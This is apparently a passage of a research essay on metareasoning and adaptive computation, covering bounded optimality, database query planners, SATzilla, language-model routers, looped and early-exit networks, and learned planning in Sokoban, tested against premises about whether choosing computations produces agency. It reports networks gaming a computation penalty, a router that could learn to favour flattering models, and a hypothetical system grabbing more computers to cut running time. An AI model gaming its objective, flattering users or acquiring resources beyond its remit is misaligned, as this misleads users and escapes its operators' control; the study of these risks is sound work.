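Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, conclude that type II rationality sets an impossible standard. It asks an agent to run the best computations for each decision, when finding out which ones are best may take more work than the decision itself. They ask instead which program does best on a given machine in a given range of environments. Such a program is *bounded-optimal*:

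*l*\* = argmax*ₗ* *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

The maximum is over all programs *l* that can run on the machine *M*, and *V* is how well things go on average when *M* runs the program in the environments *E*. The formula needs no separate penalty for thinking, or for thinking about thinking, because a program that takes too long over either acts late and gets a lower score. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) explains that a best program must exist because a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many. Someone still has to find that program, but designers can do much of that work before the machine has any decisions to make.

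A bounded-optimal program need not metareason. Russell and Subramanian judge agents by what they do and deliberately allow for systems that do the right thing without planning or reasoning. For a planner that always uses the same map on the same computer, the best program might well be weighted A\* with a fixed *w*, chosen by an engineer. If the planner has to handle very different maps and deadlines, a program that adjusts its own search has more to gain. Premise 2 therefore needs the condition that the problems vary enough for the benefit of controlling the search to exceed the computation that control uses.

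### Learning what to compute

If working out the best computation is too slow, a system might learn from practice which ones tend to be useful. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) observe that the benefit of computing further usually lies between the benefit of a single step and the value of perfect information, both of which are easier to work out. Their program estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of these two quantities and a third, the value of perfect information about just the part of the problem that the computation concerns. It then subtracts a weighted cost. Before going into use, the system tries different weights on practice problems and keeps those that lead to the best results.

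Callaway and colleagues tested this on choices between two and five uncertain options, with at most 24 simulations and a wide range of costs per simulation. The learned policy scored 0.654 on average, against 0.660 for the best possible policy and 0.60 for the one-step policy. Always using the whole budget scored 0.20, but this comparison overstates the learned policy's advantage, since an engineer would surely not use the whole budget when simulations had a high cost. When each simulation cost less than about 0.0003, the learned policy was no longer clearly better than using them all. If computation has almost no cost, premise 1 fails and a system gains little from choosing.

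A further test counted the time spent choosing. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and one supercomputer that can simulate the tornado's effects on one city at a time. Evacuating a city carries a penalty of 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard carries a penalty of 20. The learned policy needed a few milliseconds to pick each simulation, which then took between 15 minutes and 16 hours to run. Even at an assumed 3.6 seconds per choice, the policy lost at most one simulation over the day and led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly. Callaway and colleagues did not count the computation used for training, which a user can spread over many decisions.

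This is good evidence for premise 2 but rather awkward for premise 3. The controller reached 99% of the best possible score on the choice problems, though training adjusted only three numbers. It relied heavily on quantities that its designers supplied, and computing one of them, the value of perfect information, requires a model of the problem. Even so, a formula with three adjustable weights hardly seems like the same machinery that an agent would need to act in the world.

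### Does an agent always do at least as well?

Gwern's short proof in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an agent can always match a tool has the same form as the weak version of premise 2, since the agent can always choose only to communicate. The proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn where its actions don't help, and a long enough horizon for what it gains from exploring to outweigh what it loses by exploring. Gwern also grants that someone could accept the proof and still think the two kinds of system end up equally intelligent.

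The proof compares the *best* agent with the best tool. Developers have to use the agent their training produces, and it may fail to find a good policy that was available to it. For example, Callaway and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network, a general-purpose system that learns by trial and error, on the same choices between uncertain options. It was free to run or stop simulations exactly as the one-step policy would have done, but after 5 million training steps it scored 0.58, below the one-step policy's 0.60. Gwern's data condition covers this case, but 5 million steps is a lot of data for a problem with at most five options. The simple formula learned a better policy from fewer than a fifth as many practice problems.

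Gwern's conditions leave out the computing that the controller itself uses. In the worked example, the best policy gains about 0.003 over always running one simulation, so a controller that uses more than a third of a simulation's worth of computing per decision would do worse than the fixed rule. In the tornado example, the controller could be thousands of times slower and still take only a small fraction of a simulation's time. Whether the proof holds in practice therefore depends largely on how much computing the object-level computations need compared with the decisions about them.

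The proof also covers two very different kinds of freedom, choosing computations and acting in the world. A tool can choose all of its own computations and still only display the answer. When applied to internal choices, the proof supports letting a tool manage its own search, but not letting it carry out the plan it finds. That would need a separate argument that acting in the world improves the answer, such as Gwern's point that a system can learn more by running its own experiments.

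## Query planners, solver portfolios and algorithm selection

Databases have managed their own search since the 1970s. They are a good test of the argument because researchers have measured them thoroughly and hardly anyone thinks of them as agents.

The general problem got its name from the computer scientist John Rice. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a report that came out as an article the following year, asked how to pick an algorithm when several could do the job. Let *x* be the problem, *f*(*x*) a list of its features, such as its size, and *p*(*a*, *x*) how well algorithm *a* does on *x*. The task is to find a rule *S*, going from features to algorithms, that makes the following as high as possible on average:

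*p*(*S*(*f*(*x*)), *x*)

This metalevel decision is simple because the rule chooses once, before the work starts, whereas the programs in Hay and colleagues' model choose again after every result.

According to Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2019), in *Automated algorithm selection*, computationally hard problems rarely have one algorithm that is always best. Usually there are several good ones, and each does best on different inputs, so choosing between them is not trivial.

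### How a database plans a query

Suppose a shop's database has tables of 100,000 customers, 1,000,000 orders (ten per customer) and 1,000 products. Each order is for one product, and indexes let the database find matching rows without scanning a whole table. Someone asks which customers in a certain town have bought a book. The town has 20 customers, and 500 of the products are books.

The database could start with the customers. It would read 20 customer rows, their 200 orders, and the product for each order, a total of 420 rows. Or it could start with the books, read their 500,000 orders, and look up the customer for each one. It would then read 1,000,500 rows, about 2,400 times as many, to get the same answer.

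Now suppose the question is which customers in the capital have bought one particular lamp, and that 40,000 customers live there and the lamp has 1,000 orders. The better order reverses:

| Question | Rows read, customers first | Rows read, products first |
|---|---|---|
| Small town, any book | 420 | 1,000,500 |
| Capital, one lamp | 840,000 | 2,001 |

Over the two questions, a database that always used the same order would read at least 340 times as many rows as one that chose the better order each time.

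Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues (1979), in *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System*, explained how an experimental IBM database called System R made this choice. Its users wrote queries in SQL, a language for stating what data they wanted without stating how to find it. A planner, which database researchers call a query optimizer, then worked out in what order to join the tables and how to read each one. It gave every candidate plan a predicted cost:

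cost = pages read from disk + *W* × rows retrieved

The weight *W* sets how much processor time matters compared with reading from disk. The planner predicted row counts from stored statistics, such as the size of each table and the number of distinct values in an indexed column. Where it had no statistics, it used default guesses. For a condition like "price greater than *v*", the guess was that a third of the rows would match, a figure that Selinger and colleagues admitted had no real significance.

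There are *n*! possible orders for joining *n* tables, or 40,320 for eight. The planner didn't need to examine them all, because once it has joined some set of tables, the best way to add the next one doesn't depend on the order in which it joined the earlier ones. It therefore found the best way to join each pair, used those results to do the same for each set of three, and so on. Eight tables have only 256 subsets, though the planner also kept the best plan for each useful sort order, which adds to the total. It also put off joining tables that had no direct connection, so in the shop it would never begin by pairing every customer with every book.

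Planning a join of two tables took about as long as 5 to 20 retrievals from the database. That would not be worthwhile for a tiny query, but System R could compile a query once and run it many times. Selinger and colleagues reported that the planner's estimates of the work each plan required were often wrong in absolute terms, but that in early tests it still picked the plan that actually took the least work in a large majority of cases.

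### When the estimates are wrong

Later evidence was less favorable. In *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015) wrote 113 queries about a real film database and compared five database systems' predicted row counts with the true counts. The free system PostgreSQL was wrong by a factor of ten or more in 16% of cases with one join, 32% with two and 52% with three. The best commercial system did only somewhat better, at 15%, 25% and 36%.

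Most bad estimates come from treating conditions as independent. If one car in ten is a Honda and one in a hundred is an Accord, a planner that multiplies the two fractions estimates that one car in a thousand is both, which is ten times too few. These errors compound with each join.

To find out how much this mattered, Leis and colleagues modified PostgreSQL to accept the true counts. With its own estimates, about 36% of the queries took at least twice as long as with the true counts, and 5% took more than a hundred times as long. Many of the worst cases involved a method that compares every row of one table with every row of another. This works for tiny tables but is very slow for large ones, and the planner kept choosing it because its size estimates were too low. When the researchers disabled this method, every query finished in reasonable time and none became slower. After they also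 let the program resize its working tables as it ran, fewer than 4% of the queries took more than twice as long as with the true counts.

This result suggests that more control isn't always better. In theory, an extra option can't hurt a planner that chooses perfectly, but a planner with bad estimates can do better with fewer options. The available options also affect how hard the choice is. When Leis and colleagues added more indexes, queries generally ran faster, but 40% of them took at least twice as long as they would have with true row counts.

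One remedy is to let the planner learn from experience. Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020) report in *Bao* that earlier attempts to replace the planner with a learned one needed thousands of practice queries and sometimes made a query a hundred times slower. Bao keeps the existing planner and learns only which restrictions to put on it, such as "don't use loop joins". That restriction made one test query three times as fast but made another take almost fifty times as long, so the right choice depends heavily on the query.

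Bao has 48 such settings. For each query, the ordinary planner produces one plan per setting, a neural network predicts how long each plan will take, and Bao runs the one with the shortest predicted time. Bao also adds randomness to the network's training so that it sometimes tries plans it has less data on. It records the actual time and retrains the network after every hundred queries. On one set of 5,000 queries, Bao cut the running time from over six hours to just over three, and the bill for a rented machine from $4.60 to $2.20, including the extra hardware for training. Against a commercial database, which had a better planner, it saved only about 20%.

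Marcus and colleagues also tried letting Bao combine parts of plans from different settings, which gives it far more options, but they couldn't get the training to converge. Limiting Bao to a short list of settings also has practical advantages. Every setting gives a correct answer, and if Bao keeps making a bad choice, an engineer can write a rule that forbids it. According to *HERO* (2024), which proposes a rival to Bao, Microsoft's production version was more cautious, changing only one setting at a time and testing the changes for slowdowns.

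Even so, industry has not widely adopted learned methods, and Microsoft reported only limited gains from a Bao-style system, according to *Still Asking*, a ten-year retrospective by Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025). Users rarely notice when a query gets faster but complain when one gets slower, so a planner that is better on average may still be unacceptable. An earlier IBM planner had a subtler problem. It corrected its estimates using the true row counts from queries it had already run, but its estimates for untried plans were still much too low. Those plans therefore looked better than the ones it knew about, and it switched to them. Database researchers call this "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance".

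### SATzilla

The other classic example comes from the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Many practical problems, such as scheduling and checking circuit designs, can take this form. There are lots of programs for solving SAT, and which is fastest varies enormously. In tests by Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, a solver called Kcnfs06 finished 81% of randomly generated problems within 20 minutes but only 13% of industrial ones. Another, Eureka, finished 40% and 84%. (These figures leave out problems that none of the seven solvers in the test could finish.)

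SATzilla is a *portfolio*, a program that contains several solvers and decides which to run. The 2007 version works as follows:

1. It runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, in case the problem is easy. On a mixture of all types of problem, the first of these solved 43% within five seconds.
2. It measures 48 features of the problem. Some are simple counts, such as the number of variables. Others come from running search methods for about a second each and recording how they get on.
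3. For each solver, a formula fitted to past runs predicts the logarithm of the running time from these features.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

If measuring the features takes more than a minute, SATzilla gives up and runs a backup solver chosen in advance.

SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, where more than 30 solvers entered each category. On the mixed problems, it took 159 seconds on average, including the time to choose a solver, compared with 389 seconds for the best single solver. It also solved 20% more problems within the time limit. On industrial problems, where measuring problem features took longer, it was only about 23% faster than the best single solver.

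Any selector could gain at most the gap between the best single solver and a perfect selector, which would always choose the right solver. A perfect selector would finish every mixed problem that at least one of the seven solvers could finish in time. The best single solver finished 73% of those problems.

SATzilla uses only some of the solvers available to it, and the version for random problems kept three of the seven. Xu and colleagues point out that removing a solver can improve the portfolio because the predictions are imperfect. Nikolić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, presents a portfolio that chooses a solver based on how the solvers did on the most similar past problems, and describes it as much simpler than SATzilla and more efficient.

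### Routers between language models

AI products now use the same idea. A *router* selects which of several language models will answer a request based on its content, usually to save money on easy questions. OpenAI built one into GPT-5.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods with sending every query to the best single model, which was GPT-5 in the test of leading models. The best routers raised average accuracy by up to 4%, or matched GPT-5 at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several did worse than GPT-5 alone. The commercial service OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, though it chose from its own list of models, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

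More sophisticated routers don't seem to help much. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. One of the simplest, which picks the model that did best on similar past questions, averaged 76.95%, while the top router averaged 77.01%. Li (2025) had already argued that a well-tuned router of this kind matches learned ones.

On every benchmark, the best router was still 10 to 30 percentage points below a perfect selector. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) similarly reports that the best routers were a few points above the best single model and about twenty points below a perfect selector. Some of this gap could be luck, since a perfect selector gets credit whenever any model happens to be right. Lu and colleagues checked this on one benchmark by asking each model ten times and taking the majority result, and about 93% of the gap remained.

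Their explanation is that routers learn mostly which models are good in general, and little about which will get a particular question right. On the benchmark with nine models, about 65% of the gap came from the 14% of questions that three models or fewer answered correctly. Ten times as much training data, larger networks for reading the question and more thorough training together added only 1.24 points on average.

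SATzilla probably does better because it makes short test runs on the problem before choosing a solver. These runs are useful only because they improve the choice of the next computation. The routers in Lu and colleagues' main comparison had only the text of the question, and Lu and colleagues suggest letting future routers see the beginning of each model's attempt.

### Choosing computations without goals about the world

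Databases and SATzilla are strong evidence for premise 1 and fairly strong evidence for premise 2. The best computation depends on the input, and choosing it can save a lot of work. Routers show that premise 2 requires the system to be able to predict which computation will do well, as well as requiring that problems vary and that choosing takes little work. If the system can't predict this, a fixed choice may be just as good.

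The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. SATzilla's fitted formulas and the look-up router don't plan, but a query planner does, in the ordinary sense of the word. It predicts what each step will produce, compares whole sequences of steps and picks the one with the lowest estimated resource use.

Even so, more than forty years of query planning have not given databases goals about the world, and their design explains why. Engineers define the available plans, every plan returns the same rows, and the planner scores each one by its predicted running time. The planner's choice can delay the shop's list of customers, but it cannot leave a customer off. Similarly, the main solvers in SATzilla should all agree on whether a formula is satisfiable. These systems are therefore evidence against any version of premise 5 on which choosing computations is *enough* to produce goals about the world. They are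 less informative about Bostrom's scenario, in which the software devises its own search methods.

Routers already lack one of these protections, because different models give different answers. This difference does little harm if developers train the router on whether the answers are correct. But Li and colleagues mention a router called RouteLLM that learns from people's preferences. If people preferred flattery, such a router could learn to send their questions to the most flattering model. It would then affect what people read and believe, even though it only chooses from a short list of models.

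The plan that Bao chooses for one query also affects which data are in memory when the next one arrives. Marcus and colleagues acknowledge this but treat the queries as separate, since the effect is usually brief in the large analytical queries they had in mind. A planner scored on a whole day's queries would sometimes do better by running a slower plan now to speed up later ones. It would then be managing the machine's future state, though only the contents of its memory.

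The comparison would fail most clearly if the system could add new options to the ones it chooses from. A selector can be more capable without having this ability. *TwinRouterBench* (2026), which tests routing during multi-step work by AI agents, tries the language model Claude Opus 4.6 as a router but lets it reply only with a single digit. If the same model could write a new search program or rent another computer, engineers could no longer check every option beforehand. Even a goal as harmless as a short running time would then be less reassuring, because the system could achieve it by taking over more computers.

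## Networks that vary how much and what they compute

SATzilla and the routers choose between whole programs. Many neural networks make similar choices within a single run, from options their designers fixed. Researchers call this *conditional computation*, meaning that the input determines which parts of the network run, or for how long.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, each a word or part of one, and passes every token through a stack of layers. A standard model uses the same amount of computation for each token, whether the token ends a stock phrase or answers an exam question.

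### Choosing what to compute

Nearly every language model uses *attention*, which controls how much the network draws on each earlier token. At each layer, the network scores the earlier tokens against the current one and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses the weights to average the information stored at those tokens. With the standard formula, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Gwern counts this weighting as an action in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. But ordinary attention doesn't save any computation, because it scores every earlier token, even those that get weights near zero.

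A *mixture of experts* varies which parts of the network run on each token. It replaces part of a layer with several blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. The network can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Many of the largest language models now work this way. The amount of computation per token stays the same, because every token goes through the same number of experts.

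*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that can also skip work. At some layers, a router scores all the tokens, the *k* highest-scoring ones go through the layer, and the rest skip it unchanged. In the best version, every second layer processed only 256 of 2,048 tokens. Some of these models predicted text as well as standard ones and could generate it at least 50% faster. Models that chose the tokens at random did much worse, so the router had learned something useful about which tokens need the processing.

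The user sets *k* before training, so the network decides which tokens get the computation but not the total amount. Raposo and colleagues chose this design because current hardware is most efficient when the size of every calculation is known in advance. Whether a token is among the top *k* depends on later tokens, which don't exist yet when the model is writing, so they added a small network to predict the result. Its predictions were soon right 99% of the time.

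### Choosing when to stop

An *early-exit* network can skip its remaining layers once its prediction for a token looks certain enough. *River-LLM* (2026) estimates that this could make a small Llama model 3.3 times as fast on school mathematics problems, with a 6% drop in accuracy. The estimate leaves out the work of deciding when to stop and the problem of missing entries in the model's *cache*, where each layer stores results needed to process later tokens. When a token exits early, the skipped layers store nothing for it.

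*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) finds that early exit suits recent generations of models less well than older ones, although it still looks promising for very large models without mixture-of-experts layers. According to *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025), current early-exit models lose a lot of quality if they exit early often.

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the classic method for learning when to stop. The network applies the same step to an input repeatedly, producing a provisional answer and a halting probability each time. It stops when the halting probabilities add up to at least 1 − *ε*, for a small *ε* such as 0.01. The final answer is an average of the provisional ones, weighted by their halting probabilities, except that the last step's weight is the *remainder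 R*, which brings the total to one.

Suppose a network takes three steps on a yes-or-no question:

| Step | Halting probability | Running total | Weight | Probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The final answer gives the right option a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.70. In training, the network tries to minimize its error plus a charge for computing:

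error + *τ* × (*N* + *R*)

*N* is the number of steps and *τ* is the penalty per step, so the total penalty here is 3.3*τ*. Training works by small adjustments, but *N* can change only by whole steps, so Graves includes *R*, which training can reduce gradually.

If training raises the second halting probability to 0.8, the network stops after two steps, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and the right option gets only 0.64. The charge falls to 2.8*τ*. With the usual error measure, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right option, the error rises from 0.357 to 0.446. The third step reduces the error by about 0.09 and adds 0.5*τ* to the charge, so it is worth taking if *τ* is below about 0.18.

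In a 2016 test, networks had to tell whether a string of up to 64 binary digits contained an odd number of ones. Without the method, they were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the method and a low enough penalty on extra steps, the error fell below 5%, and the better networks took more steps on longer strings. However, the networks without the method had only one step, so much of the gain may have come from having more computation rather than from choosing how much to use.

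The results on Wikipedia text are better evidence of choice, although accuracy hardly improved. The networks took extra steps at spaces and full stops, where a new word or sentence was about to begin. They took no extra steps on random ID numbers, which are very hard to predict no matter how much a network computes. This pattern fits the value of computation, which depends on how much a step would help rather than how hard the problem is.

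### Who sets the price of a step

The penalty *τ*, which keeps a network from computing for as long as it can, has the same role as *c* in the metalevel decision problem, and somebody has to choose its value. Graves did this by trial, training 20 networks at each of dozens of values, and found that their behavior was quite sensitive to it. He suggested that the choice could be more principled if someone knew the relative financial cost of time and error. Gwern similarly says that the price of another step depends on the cost of GPUs (the processors that run the network), economic activity and how useful the results are to people.

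Economic conditions affect the network only through one number set during training, the penalty on computation. If hardware became ten times cheaper the day after training, the network would still stop computing at the same point. Designers set the penalty in much the same way for language models that reason at length. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, a survey by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), writes the objective for these models as performance minus a constant times a measure of the computation used.

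The effect of a penalty on computation depends on what it measures as well as how large it is. In a variant, Graves penalized the *average* stopping time implied by the halting probabilities instead of the number of steps the network took. The networks learned to "cheat", as he put it. They set the first halting probability just below the threshold, kept the next ones at zero, and stopped much later. The probabilities implied that such a network nearly always stopped after the first step, so the penalty was very small. The last step had a tiny weight in the averaged output, but the network made that step's output large enough to dominate.

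### Repeating a block

A *looped* language model runs each token through the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. The best-known public example is Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Its two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, use up to four loops and match ordinary models two to three times their size on most benchmarks. That advantage comes from looping, so a model that always ran four loops would have it too.

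Ouro can also vary the number of loops. After each loop, a *gate* gives the probability that the token should stop there, and the token stops when the sum of these probabilities passes a threshold that the user chooses. The gate follows PonderNet, a 2021 successor to Graves's method. PonderNet scores the answer from each step separately instead of scoring the average of the answers.

Without a correction, this kind of training drifts toward using every loop. Later loops usually predict better at first, so the gate assigns them more probability. They then get more of the training and improve further, which raises their probability again. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a term that rewards spreading the probability over all four loops.

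The designers then train the gate again to predict whether the next loop would reduce the error by more than 0.005, a threshold they also chose. This is close to a one-step policy, so it can stop too early. The target is also rather soft. If *I* is the improvement from a loop, the gate learns to continue with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−50(*I* − 0.005))), which is still 0.44 when the loop brings no improvement.

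Ouro's released code saves no computation this way. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* that it runs all four loops for every token, because later tokens may need the cached results. They instead let later tokens use the results from the last loop that each earlier token completed. This worked without retraining and cut computation by up to 30% at about the same accuracy.

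Some of that saving doesn't depend on adapting to the input. On six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming, the larger reasoning version of Ouro averaged 62.1% with four loops, 62.0% when the gate used three loops on average, and 61.8% when every token got exactly three. The gate helped more at lower settings, where an average of 2.3 loops scored 58.5% and a fixed two scored 48.9%.

Mishra and colleagues also found that hardly any tokens stopped after one loop, and most stopped at the same depth as the token before. They attribute this to the term that spreads the probability, because it applies to each token separately and so pushes easy and hard tokens toward the same pattern. They propose applying it to the average over many tokens instead.

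A learned gate may not be necessary. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions, with up to six loops. When they gave each loop a fixed share of the training and stopped looping once the leading answer was far enough ahead of the second, the best models reached 99% accuracy with about 1.5 loops on average. None of the models that learned a gate during training reached 99%. The gate set both how much training each loop received and when to stop, and this seems to have made the early answers worse.

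The results were closer on Ouro, where simple stopping rules were more accurate than the gate in five of twelve comparisons, often by very little. Popescu and colleagues estimate that the gate makes the smaller model answer 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast on four multiple-choice tests, while accuracy falls by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

### Why fixed computation is hard to beat

Loading a language model's weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so companies usually process many users' tokens together and load the weights once for all of them. This is easy when every token needs the same steps, but if one token needs eight loops and the others need two, the others may have to wait.

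Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, measured how much this matters. They trained models with up to eight loops and a *halting head* (another name for the gate). Heads trained on an average of all the loops, as in Graves's method, predicted that tokens needed fewer than four loops, but the tokens actually went through 7.6 to 7.9.

The reason is that a token's average stopping point can be well below its 90th percentile. In their example, the average is 3.7 loops, but the token has an 18% chance of needing all eight. A rule that stops only when the cumulative stopping probability reaches 90% will therefore run all eight. The same gap between average and percentile made the cheating in Graves's networks possible.

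Scoring every loop separately, with strong pressure to stop early, brought the actual number of loops down to about three. The models then predicted text slightly better than a model that ran as many loops without a head. When Wu, Heo and Tan randomly reassigned the stopping points among the tokens, about two-fifths of this lead disappeared, so the head was matching loops to tokens to some extent. But in batches of 32, each batch ran until its slowest token stopped, which took 4.4 to 4.7 loops. Most of the lead disappeared in comparison with a plain model that ran that many loops. Even without batching, the adaptive model didn't beat one trained to run about three loops every time.

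Waiting for the slowest token is an engineering problem that better scheduling can partly fix. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) replace each token that has stopped with one from another request. They also make each stopping decision one loop early, so the scheduler has time to prepare the next batch. On Ouro, this achieved up to 99% of the speedup they estimated was available. The available speedup still depends on how early the tokens stop.

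Variable depth complicates training too. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, but the fast software used to generate practice answers assumes a fixed path through the network. Simulating early exits didn't help. Training ran normally when the model always used four loops, but that didn't improve it either, so the software may not have been the only obstacle.

Operators may also have information about the right amount of computation that isn't available to the network. In *Not All Loops Cost the Same*, Du, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set the number of loops from outside the network, using one number for reading the question and another for writing the answer. On Huginn, another looped model, this let the system handle 19% more requests per second than the fastest uniform setting that met the same accuracy standard. On a looped version of the model OLMo, using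 four loops for both was fastest. For busy periods, they added a formula that reduces the loops for reading from four to two as the oldest waiting request ages from a quarter of a second to one second. A network that sets its loops from its input alone could not make that adjustment, because the input doesn't include the state of the queue.

This record doesn't fit premise 4 well. Ten years after Graves's paper, Mishra and colleagues name only two competitive public models that loop their whole stack, and one of them, Nanbeige, always uses two loops. Attention and mixtures of experts have spread much further. In both, the input determines what the network computes, while the total amount of computation stays predictable. So far, competition has favored this kind of control more than letting networks determine how long they run.

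### Whether "agency" adds anything

These networks score modestly on the four questions about agency. They are trained to minimize error plus a penalty set by someone else. Graves's halting unit and Ouro's gate each turn the network's current state into a single number, and neither needs a model of the computer or the user. Ouro's gate looks at most one loop ahead and can change only the number of loops, up to a maximum of four.

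These networks would also fail the test in *Discovering Agents* once training is over, because they would not adapt if extra steps were no longer penalized or stopped helping. Ouro's gate often matches the rule "stop when one answer is clearly ahead", which is much like the adaptive integrator's stopping rule. "Input-dependent computation" describes the trained network as fully as "agency" would, without implying goals it doesn't have.

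Graves's networks, whose halting probabilities exploited a loophole in the penalty on computation, are the best case for using the word "agency". Someone who knew only that the networks' computation depended on the input would not have expected such a strange pattern of probabilities, but someone who thought of them as optimized to keep the penalty low might have. However, the training process found the loophole by adjusting the network until the penalty fell, and the finished network just repeats the resulting pattern.

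To decide for itself how much computation a better answer justifies, a network would need to know what processors cost, who else was waiting for them and how much the better answer was worth to the person asking. That knowledge would already amount to a model of a good part of the outside world.

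## Search that networks learn for themselves

A network that skips layers or stops early chooses among a few options set by its designers. A search has more freedom because it generates the options it compares, such as sequences of moves in a game. Programmers usually write the search procedure, but a network can learn parts of it in training, and researchers have found a few networks with search-like procedures that nobody programmed.

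### Programmed search with a learned guide

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations by exploring one line of play at a time. A neural network guides the search with two outputs. Its *policy* gives each legal move a probability, and its *value* predicts who will win. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest score:

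*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average predicted result of the lines that began with this move, *P* is the policy's probability for it, and *n* is how often the search has followed it. *N* is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and *c* is a constant that engineers choose. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has explored 100 lines:

| Move | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Score |
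|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 15 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.47 |

The search explores B next because it has visited B much less than A, even though A has done slightly better so far. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how this kind of system trains by playing games against itself. Training adjusts the policy to predict how the search divided its visits and the value to predict who won. The network therefore learns to produce immediately what the search took many steps to find, which makes it a better guide for the next search.

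Engineers still designed the tree and the scoring formula. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018), which cites Russell and Wefald's work on Othello, keeps the tree but uses trained networks to choose which line to explore, evaluate positions and pass the results back up the tree. The resulting system solved 84% of levels in the puzzle game Sokoban after learning to imitate an expert.

AlphaZero supports premise 3 more directly than SATzilla, whose formulas predict running times but can't solve problems. AlphaZero's policy helps choose which moves to examine, and it can also play by itself. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine of the same type, is rated above 2600 on the website Lichess without tree search.

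### A network that plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play by reinforcement learning, in which moves that lead to rewards become more likely. They did not give their main network the rules or a search procedure. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and it carries its internal state over to the next move. They compared it with other networks, some of which had planning built into their structure. After a billion steps of training, the results on new levels were:

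| Network | Built-in planning structure | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated three-layer network | None | 99% |
| Large ResNet (a standard deep network) | None | 96% |
| I2A | Imagines future moves using a learned model | 84% |
| ATreeC | A tree of possible moves | 57% |
| VIN | Repeated updates to the value of each square | 56% |

I2A's developers had reported 90% under somewhat different training conditions, still well below 99%. Making the player stand still for a few steps at the start also raised the main network's success on harder levels by about 5%, which would not happen if the network were only looking up stored responses, because the board stays the same during those steps.

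This behavior looks like planning, but other mechanisms could produce it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined a network of this type using *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the player would later arrive there and from which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes. The network extended several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one.

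A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues altered the plans. They built 200 levels that gave the player a short route and a long one, and 200 that did the same for a box. They then edited the network's activity to mark the short route as one it would never use, and to point the network toward the long one. Depending on which layer they edited, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, and the box did so in 56% to 81%. Similar edits based on untrained probes worked 4% to 34% of the time.

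Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance, and that the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a penalty.

The researchers concluded that the circles mostly served to give the network more time to compute. Plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and they improved about 60% faster per step during circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the player to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When they retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty, it used that option instead of many of the circling steps.

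The original network had no separate control over its computing time, but it could get more by choosing harmless moves. So the same machinery controlled its play and, indirectly, how long it computed before making an irreversible push. This is good evidence for premise 3. It is also a very small example of premise 5, because the benefit of more computation changed which moves the network made.

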